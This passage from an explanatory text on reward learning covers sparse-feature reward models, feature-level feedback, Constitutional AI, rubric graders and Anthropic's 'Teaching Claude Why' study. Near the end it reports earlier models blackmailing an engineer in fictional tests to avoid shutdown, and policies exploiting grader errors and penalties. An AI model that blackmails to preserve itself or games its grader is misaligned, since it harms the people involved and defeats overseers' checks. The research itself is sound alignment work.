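| HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

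Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the last row and concluded that annotators rejected answers mentioning sustainability because it had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Political opinion is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when a user asks about it. The HH-RLHF preference carries a similar risk, because people who want a useful answer may teach a model never to admit doubt.

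Many LMArena users had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and a reward model trained on their votes got only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions right, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the others. A person had made the domain-level judgement that a harmful answer should not beat a refusal, and a program applied it by reversing 1,000 instance-level judgements. This overruled the users' preferences, so the repair is only as legitimate as the domain-level judgement behind it.

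Studies differ on whether people prefer longer answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people preferred more verbose answers to more concise ones in all three datasets it examined, which included votes from chatbot arenas. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) lists conciseness among the strongest preferences in arena votes, along with thoroughness. Both findings could be right if people like brevity in itself but better answers tend to be longer. Votes alone can test this only if enough pairs contain a better answer that is also shorter.

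#### Reward models with readable parts

Features like these can serve as the reward model itself. In the study by Movva and colleagues, a weighted sum of the sparse features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, or about two thirds of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing. *SparseRM* (2025) also builds its reward model on a sparse autoencoder, and training it takes little compute and data. For simpler tasks, Kalra and Brown's *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* learns rewards from preferences as decision trees that a person can inspect.

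The feature names warrant the same caution as the names in a concept bottleneck. Some annotators had written down why they chose an answer, and their explanations matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The names are therefore informative, but the features only correlate with people's choices and may not have caused them.

A readable model lets an engineer choose what to adapt to each user. Annotators disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bullet points, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only the weight on this feature for each person improved predictions by up to 1.1 points of AUC after 16 conversations. The gain is small, but this adjustment can't also tailor answers to people's politics.

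### Asking people which features drove a choice

A program can ask people for their reasons instead of inferring them from thousands of choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with imaginary mushrooms that differed in six features, including colour, smell and weight. People chose the better of two mushrooms, and the program could collect two kinds of extra information.

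The first was a choice about each feature, such as which mushroom had the better colour. The program applied the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices too and minimised

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{examples}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

where each $L$ is the loss on one kind of choice. Equal weight for both, $\beta = 0.5$, worked best.

The second was a description of the features that mattered. The program treated any feature the person left out as irrelevant to the choice. It then copied the pair, swapped the values of the unmentioned features and kept the person's choice. If someone picks the 400-word answer "because it's more accurate", the program adds a counterexample in which the more accurate answer has 200 words and the other has 400. Fitting both pairs gives a weight of 1.10 for accuracy and 0 for length. With four unmentioned features, one choice yields up to 15 extra pairs.

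A feature that someone doesn't mention might be irrelevant in general or only in that comparison. A person who ignores the difference between 200 and 400 words may still object to 4,000. Peng and colleagues chose the second, more cautious reading, so their program swapped only the values already in the pair.

In simulations and in a study with 36 people, the combined method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method using choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. The researchers gave participants the scoring rules to apply, so the study doesn't test whether people know what drives their own choices. People who judged individual features took longer and were more frustrated than people who only chose between mushrooms. People who also described the important features showed no significant increase in time or frustration, but with 12 people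 per group, a moderate increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

The swapping step is also harder for text. In a flight-booking task, GPT-4 could turn people's written preferences into a list of relevant features, and the method still beat learning from choices alone. But a flight's price is a separate value that can be swapped on its own. Peng and colleagues point out that it is hard to swap the toxicity of two chatbot answers and leave the rest unchanged.

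#### Editing the model's guesses

Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to list reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants could keep or remove three inferences about their taste, while others could change the strength of the inferences, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The method combined the answers into expected weights $\bar\theta$ and added $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss as a soft constraint.

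In the experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy on choices the model hadn't seen.

| Change to the reward model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 more | −0.7 (not significant) |
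| Named dimensions, plus changing their strength | +2.3 more | +2.6 more |

The largest gain came from the language model's knowledge of what people tend to care about, so it required no extra feedback from the participants. However, random dimensions are a weak baseline. Compared with ten dimensions chosen to capture as much of the variation between options as possible, the named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about the same on films. The benefit of people's edits was largest after only a few choices and faded as they made more.

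People who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the edited summary of their taste to the unedited one, but the edited summary didn't predict their choices any better. As with LIMEADE, people's approval was weak evidence that the model had improved.

### A robot that names the feature it is unsure about

People can also teach a reward by demonstrating a task. Someone who guides a robot's arm across a table with a full coffee cup has to keep the cup upright, and may pass the nearby laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or whether the person was busy with the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

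$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ over the movement, $\theta_i$ is how much that feature matters to the person, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it. The demonstrations depend on $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ only through their product $\beta_i\theta_i$, so a feature with an importance of 2 that the person ignored has the same effect on the demonstrations as a feature the person paid full attention to but didn't care about.

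The program looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and compares this variation with that in demonstrations from simulated teachers who did or didn't attend to each feature. It then names the feature the person most likely overlooked, using a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes that the person paid attention to that feature.

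Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real robot arm. One version gave no guidance, one first showed the robot's current behaviour, and one named the uncertain feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

The difference came mainly from how the program used the demonstrations. Without the assumption about attention, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three versions used the assumption, the differences between them were no longer significant. The question still matters because only the question justifies the assumption. An engineer who hasn't asked about the laptop has no grounds for assuming that the next demonstration is about it. A feature-level statement can therefore help the program interpret instance-level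 feedback.

The robot always named the right feature in this study, which favoured the method. Participants reported no lower workload when the robot named a feature. Five liked that version best, five preferred to watch the robot's current behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. One participant who preferred watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing movement.

### Written principles and who applies them

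Developers can also write down in advance how a chatbot should behave. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which used a list of written principles to make a model less harmful. The model first criticised its own answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A language model then chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way.

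People wrote only the principles. A language model applied them to each case, producing a large set of rewritten answers and pairwise choices, and training used this instance-level data instead of the principles themselves. The reward model could learn shortcuts from these choices, including any that the judging model used, just as it can from people's choices.

Many developers now use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a grader, usually another language model, checks one by one. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. If $c_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the number of points for that criterion, the reward is

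$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric can record exactly what is wrong with an answer, but a policy trained on the total score doesn't receive that information. An answer that gives the right dose but fails the other two criteria scores 0.5, and so does one that meets those two but gives the wrong dose. An engineer who considers the second answer unacceptable has to make the right dose a condition for any reward.

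Comparisons can also be converted into principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) derives a short list of principles that might explain people's choices, then tests the list by having language models judge with it. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the harmful ones on LMArena that Inverse Constitutional AI had missed. A list of principles that reads sensibly may therefore omit the preferences an engineer most needs to know about.

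#### Vague principles

The principle "Use plain language" applies to every answer, but it leaves the grader to decide whether a word like "hypertension" is plain. Two graders with the same rubric can therefore give a policy different rewards for the same answer. A developer can narrow the principle by adding worked examples, which are instance-level feedback again, or replace it with a criterion that a program can check, such as a limit on sentence length. Such a criterion is exact but may no longer express what the developer wanted.

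Longer documents also leave room for judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies to its general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so somebody still has to decide what a principle means for those models.

#### Graders that a policy can exploit

Training can turn a small error rate in the grader into a large problem. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of bad answers, and a policy produces 64 different bad answers to a question. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or 73%. Reinforcement learning then makes the answer that passed more likely. If it passed because it contained a phrase that the grader mistakes for medical advice, the policy will learn to include that phrase.

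Telling the policy to stay close to familiar data is not a reliable defence. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for straying from their reward model's training data, the policy exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse. A grader's record on ordinary answers also gives little assurance, because, as *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found, it may reach the same verdicts as people for the wrong reasons. It is more useful for people to read answers from the trained policy, where any flaws it has learned to exploit will be most common.

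### Teaching a model principles or cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching good behaviour to Anthropic's models. Earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different data and measured how often it took the harmful option in three such tests. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

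| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation as the test had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for the action worked much better. Data in which the user has to make the difficult decision and the model only gives advice is less like the test, but it worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases with less than a twentieth of the text.

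To build the advice data from written principles, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations and draft answers. Claude then rewrote each answer with the relevant section in view. Without this rewriting step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on applying the principle carefully to each case. Selecting answers with the company's existing reward model had worked even worse than selecting them with a prompted language model, probably because the reward model did not reliably identify good behaviour in these situations.

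Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on the principles more directly. They generated documents that discuss the constitution, along with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, and trained a model to predict the text. The documents contain no verdicts on the test cases, so the model has to infer how the principles apply. In one experiment, a large set of documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That experiment had a different starting point from those in the table, so this 19% is not comparable with the 19% reported there.

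The value of the less similar data was clearest outside the original tests. In a broader automated audit, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The two approaches would have seemed equally good on the three dilemmas alone. Test-like training can even be harmful, because the model stops failing the tests that would reveal the problem while most of the problem remains.

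These results favour teaching reasons, but they don't show that principles can replace cases. The advice data consist of cases, and the researchers had the impression that principles and demonstrations work best together. The datasets also differed in quality and in how closely they resembled the test, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of stating a principle. The experiments were all done at one company, mostly on its small and medium-sized models.

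The benefits of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model less harmful. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the benefits would last through training that rewards cheating, and they still think the rewards need to be consistent with the constitution.
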